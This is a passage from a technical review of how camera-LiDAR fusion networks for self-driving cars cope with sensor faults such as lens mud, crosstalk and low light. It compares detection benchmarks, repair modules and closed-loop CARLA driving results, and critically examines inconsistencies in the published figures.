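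Park and colleagues tested the same networks with mud masks on all six camera images and with all six images blank. All nine fusion networks for which they give both mAP scores did better with mud, by 2.0 to 10.6 points. MIT BEVFusion, for example, scored 64.8 with mud and 58.8 with blank images. Blanking every muddy image would therefore be a mistake, at least for these masks. This fits the observation in *SB-BEVFusion* that a corrupted sensor may still provide some useful information.

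A car could also switch to a separate LiDAR-only detector. MIT BEVFusion's LiDAR-only version scores 64.7, about the same as the fused network with mud, so the muddy cameras add almost nothing. CMT and UniBEV score 65.0 and 60.5 with mud, which is 2.6 and 2.7 points above their LiDAR-only versions. Both were trained with modality dropout and still seem to benefit somewhat from muddy cameras. These comparisons combine scores from different groups, so the exact margins are uncertain.

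Ge and colleagues come closest to the first kind of comparison. They replaced the same number of camera images with random noise or zeros, and tested MIT BEVFusion and MetaBEV without training them on either fault.

| Network and score | One view: noise | One view: zeros | Six views: noise | Six views: zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT BEVFusion, detection NDS | 70.7 | 70.8 | 66.9 | 67.5 |
| MIT BEVFusion, map mIoU | 56.9 | 55.0 | 25.8 | 4.1 |
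| MetaBEV, detection NDS | 70.9 | 71.0 | 68.3 | 68.3 |
| MetaBEV, map mIoU | 67.0 | 67.2 | 45.1 | 43.5 |

Detection is at most slightly worse with noise than with zeros, and MIT BEVFusion's map is much better with noise, even though noise contains no information about the road. A network can therefore perform worse with zeros than with meaningless data. However, the noise in these tests covered the whole image, while mud covers only part of it. None of these groups compared mud and black on the same patches, so Yu and colleagues' original suggestion remains untested.

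### Training on missing images helps less with mud

Training MVX-Net on missing camera images helped it only slightly when mud covered part of the lens. In the appendix to their preprint, Yu and colleagues report that this fine-tuning raised the model's average score with missing cameras from 32.7 to 45.1, but its score with mud only from 45.5 to 48.2. The original model scored 61.0 on clean data, so the training recovered 44% of the loss from missing cameras and 17% of the loss from mud.

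MoME, whose router was trained only on intact and completely missing sensors, shows a similar limit. It loses 7.6 points of mAP when all six images are blank, and still loses 5.6 when mud covers only part of each image. In Park and colleagues' tests, the router sent every query to the LiDAR decoder when the images were blank, but only 15% when they were muddy. That may be the right share if the mud covers about 15% of the relevant places, but checking this would require knowing how much the mud covers.

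Routing seems to help little when mud covers part of the lens. MoME leads CMT by 0.6 points with mud, compared with 0.9 on clean data and 6.7 when the LiDAR covers only 120°. The difference probably comes from the features in the router's local window. A blind LiDAR sector looks much like the missing LiDAR from training, but mud produces image features that are neither normal nor blank.

Training on dirt works much better. After Ge and colleagues trained MIT BEVFusion on their obstacle masks, the masks lowered its NDS by only 0.5 points instead of 2.8, and its map mIoU by 1.2 points instead of 16.6. However, its scores on clean data fell by 1.2 points of NDS and 1.8 points of map mIoU. MetaBEV's map score on clean data rose slightly, from 69.3 to 70.6, so the training does not always lower clean scores. Ge and colleagues used a predefined set of masks. If the same masks appeared in training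 and testing, the networks may have learned those particular shapes, and new dirt would lower their scores more. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by using their mud masks only for testing.

### A pedestrian behind the mud

A detector's average score can fall only slightly even when it performs much worse in one part of the scene. On a car with six cameras, a patch that covers a quarter of one camera's view blocks roughly 1/24 of the surroundings, ignoring the overlap between cameras. If traffic were spread evenly and the detector missed everything behind the patch, an mAP of 68.5 would fall to about 65.6, almost exactly what Kumar and colleagues measured with dirty cameras. Their detector probably didn't miss everything behind the dirt, since the LiDAR still covered those areas, but the average would look the same if it had.

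Objects that return few laser points, such as distant pedestrians and traffic cones, are most at risk. If a pedestrian has no LiDAR or radar return, the nuScenes score is the same whether or not mud hides them.

None of the lens-dirt experiments above reports a separate score for the covered region. Kumar and colleagues come closest. Using Simple-BEV, they project the dirty areas onto the ground and show pictures in which vehicles disappear from those areas, then reappear when LiDAR and radar are added. But their scores cover the whole scene, so they don't measure how often this happens.

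Researchers could measure the local loss with data they already have. The simulated dirt covers known pixels, and nuScenes supplies a 3D box for each object. Researchers could project each box into the camera images, calculate what share of it the dirt covers, and group the objects by that share. Comparing recall on clean and dirty images within each group would show how many covered pedestrians the detector loses. A drop in recall that also affected objects with no dirt in front of them would show that the damage had spread through the fusion network.

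## Both sensors report, but one reports bad data

Noise, blur, glare and fog can spoil a sensor's data while complete frames keep arriving on time. So can crosstalk, in which pulses from another car's LiDAR cause false returns. A check for missing data doesn't detect these faults.

Some networks that cope well with a missing sensor perform poorly when a sensor sends bad data. MoME, which sends each object query to a camera, LiDAR or joint decoder, is the most extreme example. In tests by Thai and colleagues, it scored 42.4 mAP with every LiDAR point deleted, but only 10.8 with crosstalk that displaced less than 1% of the points. MIT BEVFusion, which has no special protection against sensor failure, has a published crosstalk score of 67.3 mAP. Nobody has established why MoME scored so low with crosstalk, and the cause may lie in the test.

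### KITTI-C and nuScenes-C

Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, simulated 27 kinds of fault at five severities each. They damaged only the validation data, so the detectors had not trained on the simulated faults. They applied all 27 to nuScenes to make nuScenes-C, and 24 to KITTI to make KITTI-C. KITTI is an older dataset with labels only for objects in front of the car. The main score on KITTI-C is average precision for cars.

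The table gives nuScenes-C mAP, averaged over the five severities.

| Fault | Simulation | CenterPoint (LiDAR only) | TransFusion | MIT BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 59.3 | 66.4 | 68.5 |
| Thinned points | Delete 6% to 30% of points | 58.6 | 65.8 | 67.8 |
| Crosstalk | Add 3 m noise to 0.4% to 2% of points | 56.6 | 64.7 | 67.3 |
| Motion blur | Blur the images | | 64.4 | 64.7 |
| Strong sunlight | Add a sun to the image and 2 m noise to 1% to 5% of points | 54.2 | 55.1 | 64.4 |
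| LiDAR noise | Shift every point by a few centimetres | 45.8 | 55.1 | 60.6 |
| Fog | Degrade both sensors | 43.8 | 53.7 | 54.1 |
| Motion error | Add noise to the car's recorded movement | 11.0 | 9.0 | 27.6 |

Thinning the laser points does little harm here because the benchmark deletes at most 30% of them, compared with 90% in Kumar and colleagues' harshest test. BEVFusion loses more from small errors in every point (7.8) than from large errors in a few (1.1). The motion error does so much harm because the system uses the recorded movement to align laser points measured at different moments.

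Camera-only detectors lost more than 40% of their mAP on average across all faults, while LiDAR-only and fusion detectors lost less than 20%. But fusion helps less when the same fault affects both sensors. On KITTI-C, fog lowered the score of the fusion detector Focals Conv from 85.9 to 44.6, while the score of the LiDAR-only PV-RCNN fell only from 84.4 to 79.5. Dong, Kang and colleagues also added noise to both of Focals Conv's inputs, and it did worse than LiDAR-only detectors. On nuScenes-C the fusion networks stayed ahead in fog, possibly because nuScenes includes some bad weather in its training data.

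### MultiCorrupt and MSC-Bench

*MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested five fusion detectors on ten faults, each at three severities. The faults are darkness, excess brightness, thinned points, fewer LiDAR beams, missing cameras, blur, fog, snow, spatial misalignment and temporal misalignment. Fog uses the same visibility for both sensors, from 300 m down to 50 m.

*MSC-Bench* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses five of these faults (blur, fog, snow and both misalignments) with the same settings. It adds five other sensor faults, including crosstalk, and six pairs that combine a camera fault with a LiDAR fault, for a total of 16 types. Both benchmarks report the share of its clean-data NDS that a detector keeps. In the table below, the two middle columns are averages over only the five shared faults.

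| Detector | MultiCorrupt, all 10 | MultiCorrupt, shared 5 | MSC-Bench, shared 5 | MSC-Bench, all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMT | 86.5% | 81.5% | 82.4% | 67.2% |
| SparseFusion | 83.4% | 77.5% | 76.8% | 60.1% |
| MIT BEVFusion | 83.0% | 76.8% | 78.0% | 54.9% |
| TransFusion | 82.4% | 75.8% | 76.5% | 60.1% |
| DeepInteraction | 79.5% | 73.5% | 79.5% | 59.0% |

CMT comes first in every column. Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute its robustness to its separate camera and LiDAR features and its training with missing sensors, though they note that the training still needs testing on other designs. The order of the other detectors varies between benchmarks. DeepInteraction is last on the shared faults in MultiCorrupt but second in MSC-Bench, mostly because it keeps 58% of its NDS in fog in MultiCorrupt and 75% in MSC-Bench. In nuScenes-C results that Thai and colleagues compiled, it is slightly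 ahead of BEVFusion. A difference of a few points between detectors in any one of these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that one is more robust.

MSC-Bench's results for sensor faults need particular caution. BEVFusion keeps 44.14% of its NDS under crosstalk alone and the same 44.14% when it also loses cameras. Its scores for the other combined faults are also within 0.01 points of its scores for the LiDAR faults alone. But losing cameras alone lowers its NDS by more than a third, so the matching figures look like a mistake in the runs or the table. TransFusion keeps only 71.5% of its NDS in MSC-Bench after losing two to five cameras, whereas Yu and colleagues found that it kept 96% of its mAP with only the front camera. Something besides the cameras may have changed in the MSC-Bench test.

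The combined-fault result looks more credible for CMT. It keeps 71.7% of its fault-free performance after losing cameras, 69.7% under crosstalk and 53.0% under both. If the two faults acted independently, about 50% would remain, which is close to the measured result.

### Few of these faults are localised

Most of these tests damage the whole frame. In MultiCorrupt, only missing cameras count as localised. MSC-Bench also tests lost cameras, alone and in combination.

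KITTI-C and nuScenes-C include more localised faults, nearly all in the LiDAR. "Cutout" removes patches of the scan, and five other faults thin, remove or shift points on individual objects. "Moving object" shifts an object's points and blurs its part of the image. nuScenes-C also limits the LiDAR's field of view. Crosstalk isn't localised, because the few points it affects can be anywhere in the scan.

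A limited field of view lowers BEVFusion to 27.2 mAP, and the moving-object fault lowers it to 51.6. The other localised faults lower it by only 0.5 to 5.0 points. As in the lens-dirt tests, the loss in the damaged areas can be larger than these averages show.

### How a lower clean score flatters RCE

Dong, Kang and colleagues summarise robustness as relative corruption error (RCE), the share of the clean score that a detector loses:

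RCE = (S_clean − S_corrupted) / S_clean

RCE is 1 − R, where R is the robustness ratio used with nuScenes-R, so a lower RCE is better. Like R, it can improve when a detector gets worse on clean data. For example, a detector that scores 84 on clean data and 72 under faults has an RCE of 14%. If its clean score drops to 80 and its score under faults stays at 72, its RCE improves to 10%.

The effect is smaller in real comparisons. On KITTI-C, the LiDAR-only detector PV-RCNN scores higher than SECOND, which is also LiDAR-only, both under faults (72.6 against 70.5) and on clean data. Yet SECOND looks slightly more robust because its RCE is lower, at 13.65% against 13.99%.

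### MoME under crosstalk

The benchmark simulates crosstalk by moving existing points. At the second of five severities, it adds 3 m noise to 0.8% of them, or 240 points in a scan of 30,000. Thai and colleagues tested MoME at this severity. The BEVFusion scores, which Dong, Kang and colleagues published three years earlier, are averages over all five severities.

| Fault | MIT BEVFusion, mean of five severities | MoME, severity 2 |
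|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| LiDAR noise | 60.6 | 70.0 |
| Strong sunlight | 64.4 | 60.2 |
| Crosstalk | 67.3 | 10.8 |

The average BEVFusion test displaces 1.2% of the points. MoME's test was less severe, so the difference in severity can't explain the gap. But nobody has published a test of both networks on the same corrupted scans, and the two groups may have used different code.

MoME's router was trained on intact sensors and completely missing ones, but not on false returns, which partly explains the result. A scan with crosstalk looks almost normal, so the router may keep sending queries to decoders that use LiDAR. If it had sent every query to the camera decoder, the score should have been near 42.4, as it was without any LiDAR points.

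That would explain why MoME didn't fall back on its cameras, but not why so few displaced points ruined the LiDAR and joint decoders. At the same severity, the sunlight test adds 2 m noise to 2% of the points and also damages the images, yet MoME scores 60.2, which is 49 points higher. The sunlight noise lies in the direction of the sun, so it may affect less of the scene, but such a large gap is still surprising.

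CMT, the network MoME builds on, doesn't seem especially sensitive to crosstalk either. In MSC-Bench, which corrupts 3% to 12% of the points, CMT keeps 70% of its NDS and BEVFusion keeps 44%, the reverse of the order here, though BEVFusion's figure is one of the doubtful ones. Crosstalk can still severely degrade some detectors. On KITTI-C, it lowered the score of 3DSSD, which works on individual laser points, from 80.0 to 46.5, while Focals Conv lost less than 0.1.

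There is therefore a serious possibility that the test applied crosstalk to MoME's input incorrectly. Thai and colleagues don't discuss MoME's low score, except to list crosstalk among the faults where their own method helps. Running MoME, CMT and BEVFusion on identical scans would show whether the low score is real. If it is, forcing MoME's queries through each decoder in turn would show whether the router or the LiDAR features cause it.

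The crosstalk result changes MoME's overall ranking. Across the 21 faults that Thai and colleagues tested, MoME has an RCE of 12.6% and BEVFusion 10.4%. Without crosstalk, MoME's RCE falls to 9.0% and BEVFusion's rises to 10.8%.

Real crosstalk may also behave differently from the simulation. *SSCATeR* (2025) describes a test with real interference between LiDARs. It attributes 20 of the 106 false detections by PillarNet, a LiDAR-only detector, to crosstalk, and reports no missed objects that could reasonably be blamed on crosstalk.

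### Dim images can be worse than blank ones

MoME shows a similar weakness when the camera data is corrupted, and this comparison is fairer. In *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection*, Dong, Thakkar and colleagues ran six networks on the same corrupted samples, with all six cameras affected and the LiDAR intact. The table shows mAP at the highest severity.

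| Network | Clean | Low light | Rain on lens | 60% of image covered | All images blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT BEVFusion | 69.2 | 58.8 | 60.0 | 64.6 | 62.6 |
| UniBEV | 65.3 | 55.4 | 56.5 | 61.5 | 56.7 |
| CMT | 70.1 | 55.4 | 58.9 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| DeepInteraction | 68.9 | 58.8 | 54.4 | 59.5 | 53.7 |
| SparseFusion | 70.5 | 55.9 | 60.4 | 64.4 | 55.4 |
| MoME | 72.1 | 44.6 | 50.7 | 64.1 | 63.8 |

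MoME is the best of the six with blank images and the worst in low light, where it would gain 19 points if the car switched its cameras off. BEVFusion, UniBEV and CMT also score 1.3 to 6.6 points higher with blank images than with dim ones.

The low-light setting is extreme. It raises each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the power of 5.5, which turns a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 into 0.02, and then adds noise. The resulting images are almost black. MoME's router learned to avoid cameras that supply nothing, but a dark, noisy image may not be similar enough to a missing one for the router to avoid that camera. This is a guess, because Dong, Thakkar and colleagues don't report the router's choices.

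In all six networks, covering 60% of each image does less harm than blanking the whole image, which agrees with the results for mud. Switching off a bad camera can therefore be right in near darkness but wrong when dirt covers part of the lens. A car would need to detect the kind of damage before switching off a camera.

*SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) routes each query much as MoME does, but also gives the router a summary of the whole scene. During training, the network learns to match this summary with text descriptions of conditions such as weather and time of day. It needs no text after training.

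On nuScenes-C, SARFusion scores 69.2 mAP in fog, which Zhao and colleagues report as 7.8 points more than CMT. That lead may be too large. They list CMT at 61.4 in fog and 66.3 in sunlight, while Dong, Thakkar and colleagues list it at 66.3 in fog and 63.6 in sunlight, so one group may have mixed up its fog and sunlight columns. Dong, Thakkar and colleagues also list MoME at 67.9 in fog, only 1.3 points less than SARFusion. Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of the scene summary only on clean data, where it added 0.3 points. They did not test whether it would stop a router from trusting dim images or false laser returns.

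### Boundary Feature Repair

Thai and colleagues' own remedy, Boundary Feature Repair, leaves the finished detector frozen and corrects the features just before the detector uses them. For camera features C, the correction is:

C′ = C + γ ⊙ R(C)

R is a small network of three convolutions, and γ holds one learned scale per feature channel. Every scale starts at zero, so at first C′ = C and the detector works exactly as before. Training then adjusts γ and R to reduce the detection error. Because γ multiplies R's output, training can't improve R until γ has moved away from zero, so the correction grows gradually.

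The LiDAR version builds several alternative sets of features, for example from the individual points, and compares each with the original B:

B′(x) = B(x) + γ ⊙ Σ wₑ(x) [Bₑ(x) − B(x)]

The weights wₑ(x) vary by location, so the module can change the features in one place without changing them elsewhere. Training adds simulated faults to each sensor independently, and an extra penalty discourages LiDAR corrections when the LiDAR data are clean. The car doesn't need a clean copy of the data or a label for the fault.

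Applied to MoME, the combined camera and LiDAR repair has mixed effects in the nuScenes-R tests.

| Test | MoME | With repair | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 71.19 | 70.65 | −0.54 |
| LiDAR covers 120° | 48.20 | 50.50 | +2.30 |
| Only 4 LiDAR beams | 54.80 | 55.38 | +0.58 |
| Mud on lenses | 64.10 | 64.59 | +0.49 |
| Objects lose laser points | 69.50 | 69.16 | −0.34 |
| No LiDAR | 42.40 | 42.08 | −0.32 |

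According to Thai and colleagues, the contrast arises because the method can use only evidence that is still in the current frame. Without any laser points, the LiDAR repair has nothing to work on.

By the estimate used for blind sectors, MoME falls 3.8 points short of a perfect switch at 120° without repair, and 1.1 points short with it. The repair module therefore seems to help MoME combine the working third of a scan with the empty two thirds. However, Thai and colleagues trained each model only once, so changes of half a point may be due to chance.

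On the 21 nuScenes-C faults, repair lowers MoME's RCE from 12.6% to 10.5%. About a third of that improvement comes from the lower clean score, since the RCE would be 11.2% with the original clean score. The average mAP under faults rises by 1.0 point, and more than half of that gain comes from sunlight and crosstalk. Even after repair, the crosstalk score is only 16.3, far below MoME's score without any LiDAR.

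### A reliability map that looks for missing points

Dong, Thakkar and colleagues' Post Fusion Stabilizer also leaves the detector frozen, but it corrects the BEV grid after fusion. One block corrects the whole scene, a second maps the reliability of individual cells, and a third uses that map to determine where to add corrections.

The map's training target in each cell is:

T = min(1, points after the fault / points before it)

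If 5 of a cell's 20 points remain, its target T is 0.25. Cells that were originally empty get a target of 1. This target works for missing points but not for false ones. If crosstalk puts a point in an empty cell, the target is still 1, and if it adds 2 points to a cell with 20, the formula caps the target at 1. Training on crosstalk with this target would train the map to rate false points as reliable. The map would show the fault only in cells that had lost points.

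The stabilizer raises BEVFusion's score from 58.8 to 63.2 mAP in low light and from 60.0 to 63.6 with rain on the lens, without lowering its score on clean data. When the LiDAR loses a 90° sector, the stabilizer raises BEVFusion from 54.7 to 56.9 and UniBEV from 56.5 to 60.7. The sector test is closest to the map's purpose, but Dong, Thakkar and colleagues did not include it when they tested the blocks separately. They did test the blocks separately with fewer LiDAR beams, where adding the map raised BEVFusion from 11.9 to 14.9 and UniBEV only from 26.4 to 26.5.

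Some baselines in the stabilizer paper look wrong. It lists an NDS of 59.7 for BEVFusion on clean data, compared with 71.4 elsewhere. Adding the stabilizer raises NDS to 71.2 but mAP by only 0.3, so the mAP gains are safer evidence than the NDS gains. The paper also lists a score of 12.1 for BEVFusion with few LiDAR beams, whereas Park and colleagues report 46.4 with four beams.

The stabilizer also helped on 200 frames that the group recorded with its own car, which has one camera and one LiDAR. Without further training, it raised BEVFusion's mAP from 32.9 to 35.3 by day and from 24.1 to 29.2 at night. It adds about 6 milliseconds to the 71 milliseconds that BEVFusion takes.

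### SB-BEVFusion and RoboFusion

*SB-BEVFusion* replaces the concatenation in MIT BEVFusion's fusion step with a plain average, and trains the later layers on a shuffled mix of data from both sensors together, from LiDAR alone and from cameras alone. Like UniBEV, it uses only the remaining sensor's features when the other is missing, but it gives a sensor degraded by fog or noise its usual weight.

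Its researchers tried several ways to merge the two grids and chose averaging because it kept the largest share of its clean-data NDS under five of the MultiCorrupt faults, none of which is localised. Ranking the merging methods by average NDS under those faults gives a different order.

| Network | Average NDS under faults | Reported share of clean NDS |
|---|---|---|
| MIT BEVFusion | 52.7 | 74.9% |
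| UniBEV | 52.5 | 76.6% |
| SB-BEVFusion, averaging | 53.2 | 76.8% |
| SB-BEVFusion, attention | 53.6 | 75.4% |
| SB-BEVFusion, larger value | 53.8 | 75.9% |

Keeping the larger of the two values in each position gives the best detections under faults, but averaging has the best ratio because its clean score is lower. UniBEV has the second-best ratio and the lowest actual score in the table. Averaging's lead over UniBEV is also doubtful, since the averaging version's listed clean NDS of 69.7 would give a ratio of 76.3%, not 76.8%. The gains from training are clearer when a sensor is missing. With LiDAR alone, SB-BEVFusion scores 64.5 mAP, compared with 56.4 for BEVFusion. With cameras alone, it scores 20.0, compared with 1.1 for BEVFusion and 35 for UniBEV.

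*RoboFusion* (2024) relies on a stronger image network, SAM, which is a large general-purpose model for outlining objects. It filters noise from SAM's image features and adjusts their weight in fusion. Thai and colleagues compare RoboFusion's largest version with Focals Conv on 20 KITTI-C faults.

| Network | Clean | Average under faults | Snow | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focals Conv | 85.9 | 73.7 | 34.6 | 42.0 | 45.1 |
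| Focals Conv with repair | 86.0 | 77.0 | 54.7 | 62.2 | 60.3 |
| RoboFusion | 88.0 | 81.7 | 85.3 | 86.5 | 85.5 |

RoboFusion's lead comes almost entirely from the weather faults. Over the 16 other faults, it averages 80.7, against 80.0 for the repaired Focals Conv. Its snow score is remarkable because the best LiDAR-only detector in Dong, Kang and colleagues' tests reached only 52.4 in snow. On nuScenes-C, RoboFusion's lead over BEVFusion is much smaller in snow (67.1 against 62.8) but still large in fog (67.0 against 54.1). Under LiDAR noise, it scores lower than BEVFusion (57.8 against 60.6). The largest version processes about 3 frames per second and the smallest 6, which is slow for a moving car.

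## A simulated car drives with a damaged sensor

Detection tests score each recorded frame separately, so missing a car in one frame doesn't change the frames that follow. In a closed-loop test, the system drives the car, so a steering error in one frame changes what the sensors record in the next. Tao and colleagues ran a closed-loop test in the driving simulator CARLA, with faults in the camera, the LiDAR or both. Their network, VG-SAF (variance-guided spatial attention fusion), estimates how badly each part of the sensor data is damaged and gives the damaged parts less weight.

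VG-SAF drove better than two other fusion networks under all three groups of faults. However, the published scores do not separate localised faults from the others or show how much of the lead comes from the gates.

### The Longest6 routes and the driving score

The test uses Longest6, a benchmark from *TransFuser* (Chitta, Prakash and colleagues, 2022). Its 36 routes are the six longest in each of six simulated towns, and they average 1.5 km. Traffic is as dense as the simulator allows, and the routes include dangerous situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out from a hidden spot. Each route has its own combination of weather and daylight, so even a car with undamaged sensors sometimes has to drive at night or in heavy rain.

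Route completion is the percentage of the route that the car covers, with a deduction for driving outside the lanes. The infraction score starts at 1, and every violation multiplies it by a penalty: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for a vehicle, 0.65 for a fixed object and 0.70 for running a red light. For each route:

driving score = route completion × infraction score

A car that covers 90% of a route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 90 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 37.8. The benchmark score is the average over all routes. Chitta and colleagues also tested a rule-based driver that reads the true positions of all traffic from the simulator, and it scored only 76.9.

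### TransFuser and equal weighting

The main baseline is TransFuser, a driving network designed by Chitta and colleagues (distinct from the detector TransFusion). One encoder processes the camera images and another processes a top-down grid of laser points covering 32 × 32 m in front of the car. At four stages, attention layers combine each of the 110 image features and 64 LiDAR features with information from all the others. This helps the network relate a distant traffic light to the cars crossing a junction, but it also means that features from a muddy patch can affect all the others. TransFuser then averages each sensor's features over the grid, adds the two averages and predicts four waypoints. A simple controller turns these into steering, throttle and braking.

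The other fusion baseline has no attention between the sensors and gives both the same fixed weight. Chitta and colleagues call this design late fusion, although it merges features rather than finished detections. With healthy sensors, they report a driving score of 47.3 for TransFuser, 37.3 for an image-only version and 22.5 for late fusion. Adding LiDAR through late fusion therefore made the car drive worse than using images alone.

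### Thirteen faults, five of them localised

Tao and colleagues simulate eight camera faults and five LiDAR faults. Severity is the average of the damage mask over the frame.

| Sensor | Fault | Simulation | Kind | Severity in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Signal loss | Black, white or snow-like frame | Whole-sensor | 100% |
| Camera | Noise patches | Grainy patches, as in poor light | Localised | 10–40% |
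| Camera | Flare | Overexposed spots with a glow | Localised | 10–45% |
| Camera | Lens debris | Two to four elliptical spots | Localised | 5–30% |
| Camera | Low light | Darker image with less contrast | Frame-wide | 30–65% |
| Camera | Motion blur | Blur in one direction | Frame-wide | 23–68% |
| Camera | Ghosting | Shifted, translucent copies of the image | Frame-wide | 15–35% |
| Camera | Colour shift | Warmer or cooler colours | Frame-wide | 1–7% |
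| LiDAR | Jamming | Spurious returns across the frame | Whole-sensor | 100% |
| LiDAR | Rain or fog | Points lost depending on distance, false returns close by | Frame-wide | 20–55% |
| LiDAR | Blocked wedge | One range of directions blocked, with a few false returns close by | Localised | 8–25% |
| LiDAR | Dust | Clusters of false returns in empty cells | Localised | 5–20% |
| LiDAR | Measurement noise | Random noise in occupied cells | Frame-wide | 20–60% |

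For each route, Tao and colleagues drew one fault at random for each damaged sensor and applied it to every frame. If all faults were equally likely, about 14 of the 36 routes in each single-sensor test would have had a localised fault. But they report only averages over all the faults, so we can't tell from the driving scores whether VG-SAF works better with a muddy lens or a blurred image.

### How VG-SAF works

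The method has seven steps. The first three train the network to recognise damage, and the other four use its estimates to drive.

1. Damage a frame. The simulator corrupts a clean frame and stores the damage mask M (0 for intact, 1 for destroyed), which serves as a free training label.
2. Predict the scene and the likely error. The camera network labels each pixel (as road, vehicle and so on) and estimates its depth. The LiDAR network maps the road and locates vehicles. For every prediction, they also output a value V, trained with a loss of the form ℓ/V + log V, where ℓ is the prediction error. This loss is lowest when V = ℓ, so V learns to match the expected error.
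3. Tie V to the damage. A large error doesn't always mean damage, and a network may guess correctly behind a spot of mud. The training therefore compares the clean and damaged versions of the same frame and sets a target: log V_noisy = log V_clean + αM. With α = 3, V should rise 20-fold where a pixel is destroyed (e³ ≈ 20) and 4.5-fold where it is half damaged. For vehicle detection, α is 4.6, which gives a 100-fold rise.
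4. Reduce V to cells. The network rescales the V maps, adds the two that belong to each sensor and keeps the largest value in each cell of the feature grid.
5. Gate each cell. The network multiplies the features in a cell by g = exp(−ηV), where η is a learned positive number for each sensor.
6. Split the trust between the sensors. The network takes the lower quartile of V for each sensor and turns the two values into trust shares that add up to 1. The sensor with less apparent damage usually gets the larger share. The final share is 0.15 + 0.7t, where t is the original one, so neither sensor falls below 0.15. Training pulls the split towards one half when both sensors are clean.
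7. Plan a path and estimate its uncertainty. Like TransFuser, the network averages each sensor's weighted features and predicts four waypoints. It also predicts one uncertainty value for the whole path, using the highest V from each sensor, so a small but severe fault can raise it.

Tao and colleagues do not report the learned values of η, so this example assumes η = 0.1. A healthy cell with V = 1 then has a gate of exp(−0.1) = 0.90. Severe lens debris raised the average V to 11.75, and a cell with that value has a gate of exp(−1.175) = 0.31. If the camera's trust share t is 0.4, its final share is 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.43, and its features in that cell get a weight of 0.43 × 0.31 = 0.13.

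As in the 100-cell example, gating each cell before the network averages over the grid can remove damaged data and keep the rest. But the cells in VG-SAF are large. A LiDAR cell covers 4 × 4 m of ground, and a camera cell covers 32 × 32 pixels of the resized image. Because the network keeps the largest V in each cell, a small damaged spot can close the gate on a cell whose data is mostly clean.

The uncertainty value is meant as a warning. Tao and colleagues suggest passing it to a safety controller, which could presumably slow the car, but they don't describe one in their tests.

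### Driving scores with faults

The table shows the average driving score and the standard deviation over three runs of the 36 routes.

| Network | Camera damaged | LiDAR damaged | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VG-SAF | 42.6 ± 5.9 | 44.9 ± 5.4 | 38.2 ± 6.1 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 ± 7.3 | 36.4 ± 6.8 | 24.5 ± 7.0 |
| Equal weighting | 14.7 ± 5.8 | 16.2 ± 6.0 | 10.8 ± 5.2 |
| Damaged sensor alone | 18.4 ± 6.1 | 16.8 ± 6.5 | |

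VG-SAF's lead over TransFuser comes mostly from fewer infractions. With a damaged camera, VG-SAF completed 91.2% of the average route, compared with 84.6% for TransFuser, and its infraction score was 0.51, compared with 0.40. Hitting one vehicle lowers the infraction score to 0.60, and hitting two lowers it to 0.36. VG-SAF still drove very poorly, since a score of 0.51 corresponds to more than one collision in 1.5 km.

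Equal weighting drives badly even with undamaged sensors. Tao and colleagues attribute its low scores in their tests to the damaged sensor, whose errors pass straight into the average. But compared with the scores that Chitta and colleagues report for undamaged sensors, equal weighting keeps 65% of its score with a damaged camera and 72% with a damaged LiDAR, only slightly less than TransFuser's 68% and 77%. These percentages are rough because the scores for undamaged sensors come from a different set-up, with three cameras instead of one.

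Frame-wide and localised faults also seem to cause different kinds of accidents. The baseline tended to leave the road under low light, motion blur and LiDAR measurement noise, and to collide when there was debris on the lens or a wedge of the LiDAR's view was blocked. Tao and colleagues describe this pattern without counting the accidents. In one low-light replay, TransFuser labelled the gravel beside a curve as road, and the car drove onto it. A plausible reason for the pattern is that frame-wide damage can blur the edge of the road everywhere, while a localised fault can hide a single car.

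### Is the lead real, and do the gates explain it?

Three runs per network are few for scores that vary this much. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between VG-SAF and TransFuser is about 5 points in each column. VG-SAF leads by 10.5, 8.5 and 13.7 points, which is 1.7 to 2.6 standard errors. With so few runs, a single comparison would need a lead of about 2.8 standard errors to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Leading in all three columns strengthens the evidence for VG-SAF, but if the same trained networks drove in all three tests, one lucky training run could have raised all three scores.

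Scores on this benchmark depend partly on chance. When Chitta and colleagues trained TransFuser three times, the average scores were 49.5, 51.6 and 56.7. A single trained model's scores ranged from 44 to 59 over three runs of the same routes. They therefore recommend training each network several times, but Tao and colleagues do not report doing so.

Even if VG-SAF's lead is real, some of it probably comes from changes other than the gates, such as the separate training of its camera and LiDAR networks. Apart from the gates, VG-SAF combines its sensors much as equal weighting does, by averaging each grid and merging the results. Perfect gates could at best restore the score that the network would get with healthy sensors. For late fusion, that score is 22.5, or 33 to 41 with an added rule that stops the car when the LiDAR detects something just ahead. VG-SAF scores 42.6 and 44.9 with a damaged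 sensor. Testing VG-SAF with healthy sensors would help to settle this, but Tao and colleagues report no healthy-sensor scores for any network.

Training on faults could also be part of the explanation. VG-SAF trained on all 13 kinds of fault. Tao and colleagues write that the baselines used the same training data, but it is unclear whether this includes the damaged frames. If it doesn't, TransFuser was tested on faults that were missing from its training data. In several of the detection experiments, training on faults brought large gains without any gates.

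Tao and colleagues also generated the test faults with the same 13 methods as the training faults, although they used new routes and random seeds and made some faults more severe. The test towns had appeared in training too, since the training data covered all eight public CARLA towns. The scores are therefore little evidence of how well VG-SAF would handle a kind of damage it has never met.

### Missing comparisons

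The results don't show whether VG-SAF meets the healthy-sensor criterion, because Tao and colleagues tested the single-sensor networks only with the damaged sensor, which makes them much easier to beat. For LiDAR faults, a rough substitute is the image-only score of 37.3 that Chitta and colleagues report with a healthy camera. VG-SAF scores higher, at 44.9, and TransFuser slightly lower, at 36.4. There is no equivalent score for a car that drives with a healthy LiDAR alone.

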